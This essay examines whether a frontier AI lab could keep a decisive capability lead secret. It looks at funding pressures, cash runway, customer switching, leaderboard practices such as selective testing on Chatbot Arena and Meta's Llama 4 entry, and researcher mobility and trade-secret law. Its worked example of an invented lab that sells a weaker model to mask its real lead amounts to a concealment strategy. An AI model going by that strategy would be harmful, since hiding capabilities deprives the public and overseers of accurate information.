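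Investors in a large lab normally see its revenue, usage, costs and a roadmap of planned models. It is harder to find out whether they also see unreleased models, because anyone who has seen one has usually promised not to say so. The clearest case is GPT-4. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he saw it in the summer of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI announced it in March 2023. Microsoft, the investor with the most at stake, announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January. It was also OpenAI's cloud supplier and an existing shareholder, so an ordinary investor might have seen much less.

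### What the money seems to follow

When Anthropic announced a $30 billion round on February 12, 2026, it pointed to Opus 4.6, which it had launched the week before and described as the world's leading model on a test of economically valuable office work. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview twelve days after the announcement, so that model was almost certainly in training when the round closed. The lead investors may have heard about Mythos Preview privately, but Anthropic made its public case for the investment without it.

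Investors knew about Mythos Preview by the next round, in May, though access was still restricted. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on the day it announced the funding (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and also promised a wider release of Mythos within weeks (Fortune, 2026). This fits the prediction that disclosures cluster around funding rounds.

Investors seem to have been paying mainly for sales. In February they valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about 27 times its annualized revenue of $14 billion. In May they valued it at $965 billion, about 21 times its annualized revenue of $47 billion. They paid less per dollar of revenue after learning about Mythos, Anthropic's most impressive model, than they had before. This multiple tends to fall as companies grow, and it might have fallen further without Mythos. Still, revenue growth alone would more than account for the higher valuation.

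### What leaked investor documents revealed

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic pitch deck, the leak that bears most directly on a decisive lead. Anthropic wanted to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

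The deck revealed an ambition and a rough budget, but no existing capability. Its best-known sentence is ambiguous. Some readers took "anyone" to mean new entrants, which would mean Anthropic was predicting a small group of leaders rather than a single winner. In 2026 the leading labs were still publicly overtaking one another, so no single winner had visibly emerged.

Later leaks were almost entirely financial. In August 2025 Anthropic told investors that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028, Fortune reported. The quarterly results that Rijo gives add up to $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, already more than the forecast for the whole year. Anthropic may not have foreseen how useful its models would become, or it may have given investors a cautious number. Someone reading the leaked forecast could not have known which, and would have underestimated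 the company either way.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale the next spring. According to Smalera, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was projecting second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million.

Forecasts of training costs come closer to revealing capability, since they show how large a model a lab hopes to build. Galileo Research (2026) cites confidential financials leaked to the *Journal*, in which Anthropic's training costs peak at about $30 billion and OpenAI's reach $121 billion in 2028. A rival could learn from these figures that OpenAI planned to spend about four times as much as Anthropic, but not what either company already had.

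Unreleased models have become public in other ways. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a blog post with details of Mythos, according to The Information. Press reports may understate what investors see, because a revenue figure is easier to pass to a reporter than an impression of a demonstration. But they give little support to the idea that a secret capability gain would leak through a data room.

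### Raising money on a name

Some labs have raised billions of dollars without a product. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within three months, and a reported $2 billion more by April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released anything. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022 with ten slides and no revenue, according to Dominguez (2026).

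These investors may have seen some research in private, but they could not have seen sales. They were mostly betting that people who had built leading models once could do it again. A lab can therefore raise money on reputation instead of proof, at least up to a few billion dollars. Among the well-known cases up to the end of 2025, the largest sum was the $6.2 billion reported for Project Prometheus, a start-up co-led by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who supplied some of the money himself.

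A lab that raises money on its founders' reputations can hide what it has more easily. Unraveling puts little pressure on it to disclose, because nobody expects results from a lab that has never published any.

But $6.2 billion would cover only about a month of Anthropic's current commitments. It also falls short of the main guess in the forum post on secret intelligence explosions, which is that one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. A small lab could avoid this problem by finding a much cheaper way to train models. Otherwise it would have to go back to investors for ten times as much, and a famous name probably wouldn't be enough by then.

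### How long Anthropic could pay its own way

The largest labs may have less need to persuade investors. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in mid-2026. In November it received $91.6 billion from its share offering, before fees, and $26.0 billion from selling nonvoting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic 2026). The total is about $249 billion, not counting third-quarter cash flow or a credit line.

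But Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) put its commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. A later filing raised the total to $900.9 billion and gave a payment schedule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, apparently including that first year, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

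After the first year, the payments average about $9.8 billion a month until the end of 2030. The table shows how long Anthropic's money would last from the end of September 2026 if it raised no new capital and spent $10 billion a year, which is a guess, on staff and other costs outside these contracts.

| Quarterly sales | Starting with $131 billion | Starting with $249 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
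| $8.5 billion (half the third-quarter level) | 1.9 years | 3.2 years |
| $17.0 billion (the third-quarter level) | 3.0 years | Past the end of 2030 |

In the last case, Anthropic would reach 2031 with about $43 billion left. The payments it has agreed to so far would then fall to an average of about $30 billion a year, well below its sales of $68 billion. It would still reach 2031 even if its sales dropped by about 15% and stayed there.

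These figures are rough, with errors in both directions. Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts, since its commitments grew by $5.5 billion between the filings of November 2 and November 10. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If they did, Anthropic could not easily cut its bills to match, because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

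However, a lab pays only as its suppliers deliver the capacity, so construction delays would make its cash last longer. Some contracts are also easy to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under an agreement running to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

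Even with no sales, Anthropic's money would last 2.3 years, much longer than the few months an intelligence explosion might take. Before the offering, it would have lasted 1.4 years, which is also longer. So at least one lab now has enough money to keep quiet through the period when secrecy would matter most, provided it had already bought the computing power it needed.

New shareholders could do little to make the company disclose its lead. Anthropic gave its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. Shareholders who disliked the secrecy could sell, and a lower share price would make the next funding round more expensive. That threat is weak if the company can wait several years before raising money again.

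OpenAI depends on investors much more. Smalera cites a report that its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion and its operating margin about −122%, which implies a loss of about $7 billion in three months. The $122 billion round it reported in March would cover more than four years of losses at that rate. But its leaked forecast for training spending in 2028 is $121 billion, so one year of training could use up nearly the whole round.

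OpenAI will therefore have to go back to investors, and they do not seem willing to pay whatever it asks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) described OpenAI's latest private valuation target of $1.25 trillion as reduced. If OpenAI had a decisive lead that investors did not know about, its owners would be selling shares far too cheaply, as in the Bhattacharya-Ritter model. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI has no such lead. Otherwise, either it thinks secrecy is worth selling at a low price, or it has told investors about the lead in confidence and they are unconvinced.

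### Funders who need no public story

A parent company can pay for a lab without a funding round. The $62 billion that Alphabet spent buying back its own shares in 2024 would have covered most of what Anthropic owes for the coming year. Google DeepMind only has to convince a handful of Alphabet executives, who work under the same confidentiality rules and have no reason to tell competitors. Alphabet's shareholders may ask why the company is spending so much, but Alphabet can cite its search and cloud businesses.

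Founders are a less reliable source of secret money. Most of their wealth is in company shares, and selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of a listed company would be very public. A founder can instead merge the lab with a larger company and draw on its money, as Elon Musk did when he merged xAI with SpaceX in February 2026. But SpaceX then went public, and in its filing it named Grok 5 as a model still in training, though it didn't say how good the model was.

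A state could fund a lab from a classified budget, but it would want a great deal of control in return. State investment funds, however, behave much like other large investors. When GIC led Anthropic's February round, it published its own announcement praising the company's market position (GIC, 2026).

Suppliers may be the most useful funders for a lab that wants to keep its progress secret. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, and that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon may invest up to $20 billion more, depending on commercial milestones. A supplier gets some of its money back as orders, so it has a reason to invest even if it learns nothing about unreleased models. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so a lab that had to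 show one of them its best work to get the money would be revealing it to a competitor.

### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be an investor's account of whether anyone in a completed round saw test scores or a demonstration from an unreleased model before committing money. Such accounts sometimes come out in lawsuits. OpenAI's prospectus could also help if it dates the company's main internal advances, because outsiders could then check which ones it already had when it raised the $122 billion.

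Anthropic's public disclosures can test whether labs reveal their internal models because they need money. If so, Anthropic should describe its internal models later and in less detail in 2027 than it did in 2026, because it now has enough money to wait. If it keeps disclosing them as quickly as before, the pressure must be coming from somewhere else, such as its customers, its staff, the law or its own safety policy.

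## Do customers and benchmark rankings force labs to show their best models?

Customers and benchmark rankings push a lab to offer something about as good as its rivals' products, at a price buyers will accept, but they don't force it to offer its best model. A lab far enough ahead could keep its customers with its second-best model, though it would give up some revenue, because a bigger advantage would let it charge more.

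The argument that labs are forced to show their best models is that buyers can easily compare models and switch. Business customers usually connect their software to a lab's model over the internet, and they can often move to another lab's model with small changes to their code. They can use public benchmark scores to decide which models to try. If a lab kept its best model in-house while a rival sold a better model than any the lab offered, the lab's customers would have little reason to stay.

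### How quickly customers leave

Replit, whose app writes software from users' descriptions, moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI in the months before late October 2026. The code changes took hours and switching Replit's products took a few days, according to Parekh, who was retelling a report in The Information. OpenAI had offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would not extend an earlier discount unless Replit promised to spend more.

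Replit did not leave Anthropic completely. Pingoru's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026) recorded that Replit was still reporting faults with Anthropic's models on December 2. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) describes how its software now chooses a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. Moving work between labs has therefore become routine.

The software firm Rippling shifted from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's almost as sharply. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of its engineers' coding work and OpenAI's did 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. By October, OpenAI's share was 52% and Anthropic's was 18%.

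These cases show that large customers can move fast, but their main reason was price. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to cut costs and OpenAI was cheaper. Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* that an 80% price cut helped persuade Replit to use Luna. OpenAI also released better models that year, so price may not be the whole explanation. Still, a lab that can win customers with a discount can compete without revealing its best work.

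The spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is better evidence that a good product attracts customers. Bratton's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that companies moved to it en masse between late 2025 and early 2026, and that it later proved hard to displace. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) cites spending data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software to businesses. Among Ramp customers buying AI tools for the first time, Anthropic's share of spending rose from about 40% in early December to over 73% by mid-March.

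Established customers moved more slowly than new buyers, who have no existing setup to replace. The share of all Ramp's customers paying for Anthropic rose from 17% to 20% in January, which Ramp's economist called a breakthrough month, while OpenAI's slipped from 37% to 36% (Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026)). Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026) noted that once a company has set up its tasks on one lab's platform, it can find leaving difficult even when the bills are painful.

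Fast switching also makes withholding a model less risky. If Replit can leave in a few days, it can return just as quickly, so a lab that held back too much could release a better model and win back many of the customers it lost. The lab should worry most about customers that switch slowly, because they might not return for years.

### How a crowd-voted leaderboard works

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, so beating a strong opponent counts for more. On the site's chess-style scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests. Willison (2025) wrote in April that people were judging billions of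 dollars of investment by these scores.

That month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the leaderboard of favoring a few large companies. Developers could test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers assembled data on two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025. Some of these contests involved unreleased models under false names. Meta had tested 27 such models just before it launched Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Meta's total was 43 when models on LMArena's separate leaderboard for interpreting images were included.

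Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can inflate that score even if the versions are equally good. Votes are noisy, so identical models will get slightly different scores. If the typical error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average.

How much developers gain in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues' paper reports inconsistent results from a simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions but about 50 from testing twenty. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent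 from 50% to about 52%.

The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard. They entered one small model twice, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlap. They do, but the researchers were criticizing the practice of choosing the luckier of two noisy scores. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. New votes would remove the part of that difference due to luck, but not any part due to voters preferring one version.

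Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, that any developer could do the same, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

Entering more models also lets developers collect more of the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how the model would do with human voters.

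A lab that shows a model to strangers on the leaderboard gets publicity and data in return. But a lab can withhold a high score as easily as a low one, so its ranking doesn't prove that it has no better model.

### The Llama 4 episode

A lab can also earn a high ranking with a model it doesn't release. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, its head of generative AI said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison, 2025), which put Meta second. The Decoder reported that the entry dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting.

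Three days after the launch, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customized to appeal to human voters (Willison (2025)). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked higher on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, at 15th of 101 models at launch (Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*).

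Meta's entry made its product look better than it was. A lab that wanted to hide its strength could use the same method. It could tune a modest model to please voters, take first place, and never let outsiders try its strongest model. The lab would meet the demand for a good score while appearing to the public to have only a small lead.

### Launches within days of each other

If competition forces labs to show their best models, rivals' launches should come close together, and some have. Google's Gemini reached the top of Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and a newer Gemini took the lead back the next day. On March 4, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top.

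Singh and colleagues, who collected these examples, call their observations anecdotal. The dates are those of leaderboard results, which depend partly on how fast votes come in, rather than those of launches. Some launches would also fall close together by chance. If four labs each launched three major models a year on random dates, there would be about a 36% chance that two different labs would launch on the same day or on consecutive days at least once that year. A convincing study would have to list every major launch over several years and show more near-coincidences than chance would produce. Even then, the excess might arise because labs avoid the same holidays or aim for the same conferences.

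Google could not have developed a new model in the day after OpenAI took the lead in November 2024, so it must have had the second Gemini nearly ready. Singh and colleagues infer that Google was testing several versions in parallel. If Google released the second Gemini because of OpenAI, competition did bring a model out, but the episode also shows that a lab can keep a model in reserve until it needs it. It doesn't show that Google was holding back anything much better.

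### What rivals gain from a release

Once a model is on sale, rivals can pay to use it and distill it by training their own models on its answers. They also learn which tasks are now possible. A lab can try to block distillation by banning suspicious accounts, but it can't stop people from seeing what its product does.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Developers may find it harder to match frontier labs in that field, or general benchmarks may make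 open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Neither figure measures how fast distillation works, since open-weight developers also do their own research. Both also compare only released models. If a lab sells its models six months after its staff start using them, an open-weight model three months behind the public version is roughly nine months behind the internal one. Hiding a lead would even shorten the measured delay. If the leading labs stopped releasing better models for three months while open-weight developers continued to improve, the gap on public charts would close regardless of the leading labs' internal progress.

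Open-weight models also limit what a lab can earn by releasing its own models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can hold down everyone's prices without winning much of the market. Quartz (2026) reported that the head of the start-up Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese model, and expected to save millions of dollars. In August 2026, Anthropic's customers were reportedly choosing cheaper alternatives to its most powerful model (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO*, 2026). If many buyers don't want the best model at the price a lab would charge, the lab gives up less by keeping it secret.

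### When the second-best model is enough

Customers choose among the models on sale, so a lab only needs to sell one that beats its rivals' products. Suppose Northgate, the invented lab from earlier, has an internal model that can complete 65% of the tasks its customers set. It sells its second-best model, which completes 55%, while the best rival model completes 50%. Northgate uses its internal model to speed up its research, so its real lead grows, but each quarter it sells a model only five percentage points better than the best rival product.

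| Quarter | Rival's best model | Model Northgate sells | Northgate's internal model | Lead customers see | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 55 | 65 | 5 | 15 |
| Second | 54 | 59 | 75 | 5 | 21 |
| Third | 58 | 63 | 85 | 5 | 27 |
| Fourth | 62 | 67 | 95 | 5 | 33 |

Northgate has the best product on the market all year. Customers see a close race, with Northgate and its rival each improving by four points a quarter. After the first quarter, Northgate's second-best model would be too good to sell without revealing its lead, so it would have to sell a weaker one. This could be a small, distilled version that also costs less to run.

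Withholding the best model is still expensive. Suppose a completed task is worth $1 to a buyer, both companies' models cost the same to run, and the rival sells at cost. Northgate can then earn about $1 on every 100 tasks for each point of its visible lead. If customers buy 100 billion tasks each quarter, its five-point lead earns it $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion over the year. If it sold its internal model each quarter and the rival gained nothing from the releases, it would make $96 billion over the year.

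The more easily rivals can copy a released model through distillation, the less a lab loses by withholding it. Suppose the rival can, within a quarter, copy any model Northgate sells to within five points. If Northgate always sells its best model, it leads by 15 points and makes $60 billion over the year. Selling the weaker models instead costs it $40 billion, compared with $76 billion without distillation, and it ends the year 33 points ahead rather than 15. Whether the extra 18 points are worth $40 billion depends on what Northgate can do with them besides selling access.

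Anthropic's sales in early 2026 show that a lab can grow very quickly while its best model is off the market. Its annualized revenue more than tripled between February and May, and for most of that time its staff had Mythos Preview while the general public did not. The products customers could buy were evidently good enough to support that growth, though some customers may have chosen Anthropic partly because they had heard about Mythos and expected to get it soon. A lab that hid its model entirely would not have that advantage.

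A lab with only a small visible lead is vulnerable to a rival willing to lose money. According to Parekh, OpenAI projected computing costs well above its revenue for 2026, so its sales could not pay for the discounts it was offering. A lab could respond by cutting its prices too. Anthropic told partners that its gross margin on existing models was around 75%, meaning that serving them took about a quarter of what customers paid. It could therefore have matched a 30% discount and still had a gross margin of about 64%. It chose not to match the discount for Replit, but a lab protecting a secret lead might be more willing to cut prices.

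Some customers need more than the second-best model. A company looking for a particular kind of software flaw may get nothing from a model that almost finds it, and would pay a great deal for one that does. If many valuable tasks were like this, a lab would lose far more by withholding its best model than the example suggests. Northgate also can't see what its rival is keeping in-house. If the rival suddenly released a model that completes 70 tasks, Northgate would need a better one ready to sell, with its safety testing already done. From outside, the most visible sign that a lab held models in reserve would be that it regained first place within days whenever it lost it, though a lab that tested many versions at once could look much the same.

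## Can a lab hire and keep researchers without letting knowledge out?

A lab can probably hire and keep good researchers while protecting most of its methods for several months, perhaps a year. It is much harder to stop them from revealing that the lab has made a big advance. Researchers let knowledge out when they publish papers, move to a rival, or talk to friends, reporters or the public. A lab can restrict publication fairly easily, but it has less control over job changes and very little over what researchers say.

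### The price of not publishing

Many researchers want to publish, because papers build their reputations and help them get their next job. An employer that forbids it might have to pay them more. Comparing salaries across employers wouldn't show this, since the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, instead compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received. The jobs that allowed more science paid less, and the difference is usually cited as a fifth to a quarter of salary. The result held for jobs outside universities.

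If AI researchers felt the same way and the discount were 20%, a lab that banned publishing would have to pay 25% more than one that allowed it. For 1,000 researchers who would otherwise earn $1 million each, the extra pay would be $250 million a year, which is less than two days of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. A rich lab could afford several times that amount.

Scientists vary widely around that average. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without compensation. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get better jobs wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and more capable scientists wanted more. So a lab that banned publishing would have to pay the most extra to the people it most wants to hire. AI researchers may need papers less than life scientists do, though,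 because rival labs often know who built a successful model.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google DeepMind has a tradition of publishing, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to seven current and former scientists (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). Excerpts from the report in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according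 to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

DeepMind's hiring has weakened, but probably not mainly because of its tighter publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for each one who left. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

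But a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% went to OpenAI, neither of which shares its training methods freely. Anthropic hired 22 people for every one it lost in 2025. Current and former DeepMind staff instead blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, poor morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. The new rules may have put off scientists who wanted open-ended research, but they didn't stop DeepMind from growing.

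### Moving to a rival

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a researcher can leave one of them and immediately join another. California courts also won't block a move merely because the researcher would inevitably use knowledge from the old job.

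British courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. British employers also use garden leave, in which someone who has resigned stays on full pay through a notice period but may not work for anyone else. TechSpot reports that at London-based DeepMind, people working on projects such as Gemini often face restrictions of six months, and senior researchers up to a year. Google says it uses non-competes selectively. A former employee complained that a year is "forever in AI", and ITC.ua reported that some staff had considered moving to California to escape the restrictions.

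A year of garden leave would outlast the few months that an intelligence explosion might take, but it would be less useful to a lab trying to protect a large lead for longer. If the lab did five years' worth of research in one, a researcher who had waited out the year could still tell a rival things that it would otherwise take years to discover.

Researchers change labs often. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited from its competitors to staff a new superintelligence lab, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself. OODA Loop reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match the largest offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were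 to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. The list is only a rough guide, since most moves never make the news.

Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A researcher who has worked at three labs in two years may know something useful about each lab.

Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, Fortune (2025) reported, citing the venture capital firm SignalFire. Suppose a fifth of the people who know a training method leave every two years. A lab would then lose about 11 of them in six months if 200 people knew the method, or about two if only 40 did. Not all of them would join a rival, and some would know only part of the method.

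A leading lab may also learn more from job changes than it gives away. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. If the best researchers want to work at the leading lab, they will bring their former employers' secrets when they join. But a lab trying to keep its lead secret would have to recruit on its reputation alone, or tell candidates about the lead and risk some of them joining a rival.

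Knowledge also leaked steadily in industries where people changed jobs less often. Mansfield (1985) found, using data from 100 American companies, that rivals knew about a company's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months on average. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. AI labs have closer social ties than most manufacturers did then, so their secrets might spread faster. But a lab that needed secrecy for only a few months would have enough time even if its secrets spread twice as fast.

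### What trade-secret law can stop

Without non-competes, a California lab's main legal protection is trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who improperly acquires, discloses or uses the information. The law doesn't cover a researcher's general skill, and much of what a good researcher learns at a lab, such as which experiments are a waste of time, is hard to separate from that skill.

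Elon Musk's xAI has tested the law twice. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had stolen secrets to take to OpenAI. The company said Li had confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. In September Li's lawyers, who were worried about a possible criminal case, agreed to a temporary restraining order (Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025)). Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI says he never worked there.

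xAI then sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, because although xAI said Li and another employee had copied source code to personal devices, nothing indicated that OpenAI had encouraged them (Daily Journal). xAI tried again, this time focusing on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. His slides allegedly described xAI's training recipes, which of them had worked best, and problems the company had run into.

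Judge Lin dismissed xAI's amended case against OpenAI in June. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), she reasoned that asking candidates about past work is routine in hiring, and that xAI had not plausibly shown that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing trade secrets. Even if they had known, merely receiving a secret would not have made OpenAI liable. xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

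If the ruling stands, a lab in California can ask a rival's engineers how they did their work, as long as it doesn't push them to reveal anything confidential. The old employer's best chance is to catch someone copying files, because that leaves a record, while a researcher can remember the three experiments that mattered without leaving one. Even a lab that got its case past this stage would have trouble proving that a stolen method had shaped a rival's model, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out.

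Apple is having more success against OpenAI, though that dispute is about consumer devices. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Apple says a court has ordered OpenAI to stop using its information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). OpenAI countersued on November 27, accusing Apple of learning OpenAI's plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026)). Such lawsuits can make hiring from a rival slower and more expensive, but they usually start after the information has reached the new employer.

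### What insiders say

Some talk between rivals is part of technical work. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often need unpublished know-how, and that the people most likely to have it work on similar products for competitors. Asking them takes much less work than figuring it out again.

AI researchers seem to do the same. A researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who writes as Buck regularly talks to friends at frontier labs and often hears good gossip about one lab from people at another. Most of his contacts tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others have volunteered what looked like important proprietary information.

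In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck estimates that the extra information he would get by working inside a lab would be about as useful as seeing now everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. Lab employees he asked gave similar answers. He thinks a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and an outside researcher like him does not.

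The estimate suggests that well-connected outsiders are not far behind. But it covers only information useful for making AI safe, which excludes much of what a competitor would pay for, and few people have Buck's contacts. The lag would also matter more if AI sped up research. Buck expects the labs to become more secretive at that point, and warns that gossip "might dry up".

Staff also talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely. Neither company denied in its published response that such models existed. Outsiders already knew about some of these models because both companies had announced mathematical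 results from them.

The sources confirmed that there was a gap and told the public that insiders found it alarming. They gave no test scores to measure it, and they said little about training beyond techniques that the whole field knows. Someone who wants to warn the public has no reason to reveal how the system was trained, since that would help other labs build the same thing and invite a lawsuit.

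Other insiders use their own names. The Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of AI causing human extinction above 10%, Semafor reported. Semafor's satirical list of risk factors includes a real dilemma for the labs, which is that posts by staff can bring political trouble, but staff might leave if the company stopped them from posting. Outsiders can learn from a public resignation that somebody with inside knowledge is worried, but not whether the worry comes from a new model or from a view the researcher has held for years.

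### What the law lets staff reveal

US law protects people who report to the authorities much more than those who go to the press. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither protects a researcher who tells a newspaper that the lab has a much better model, since having one is legal.

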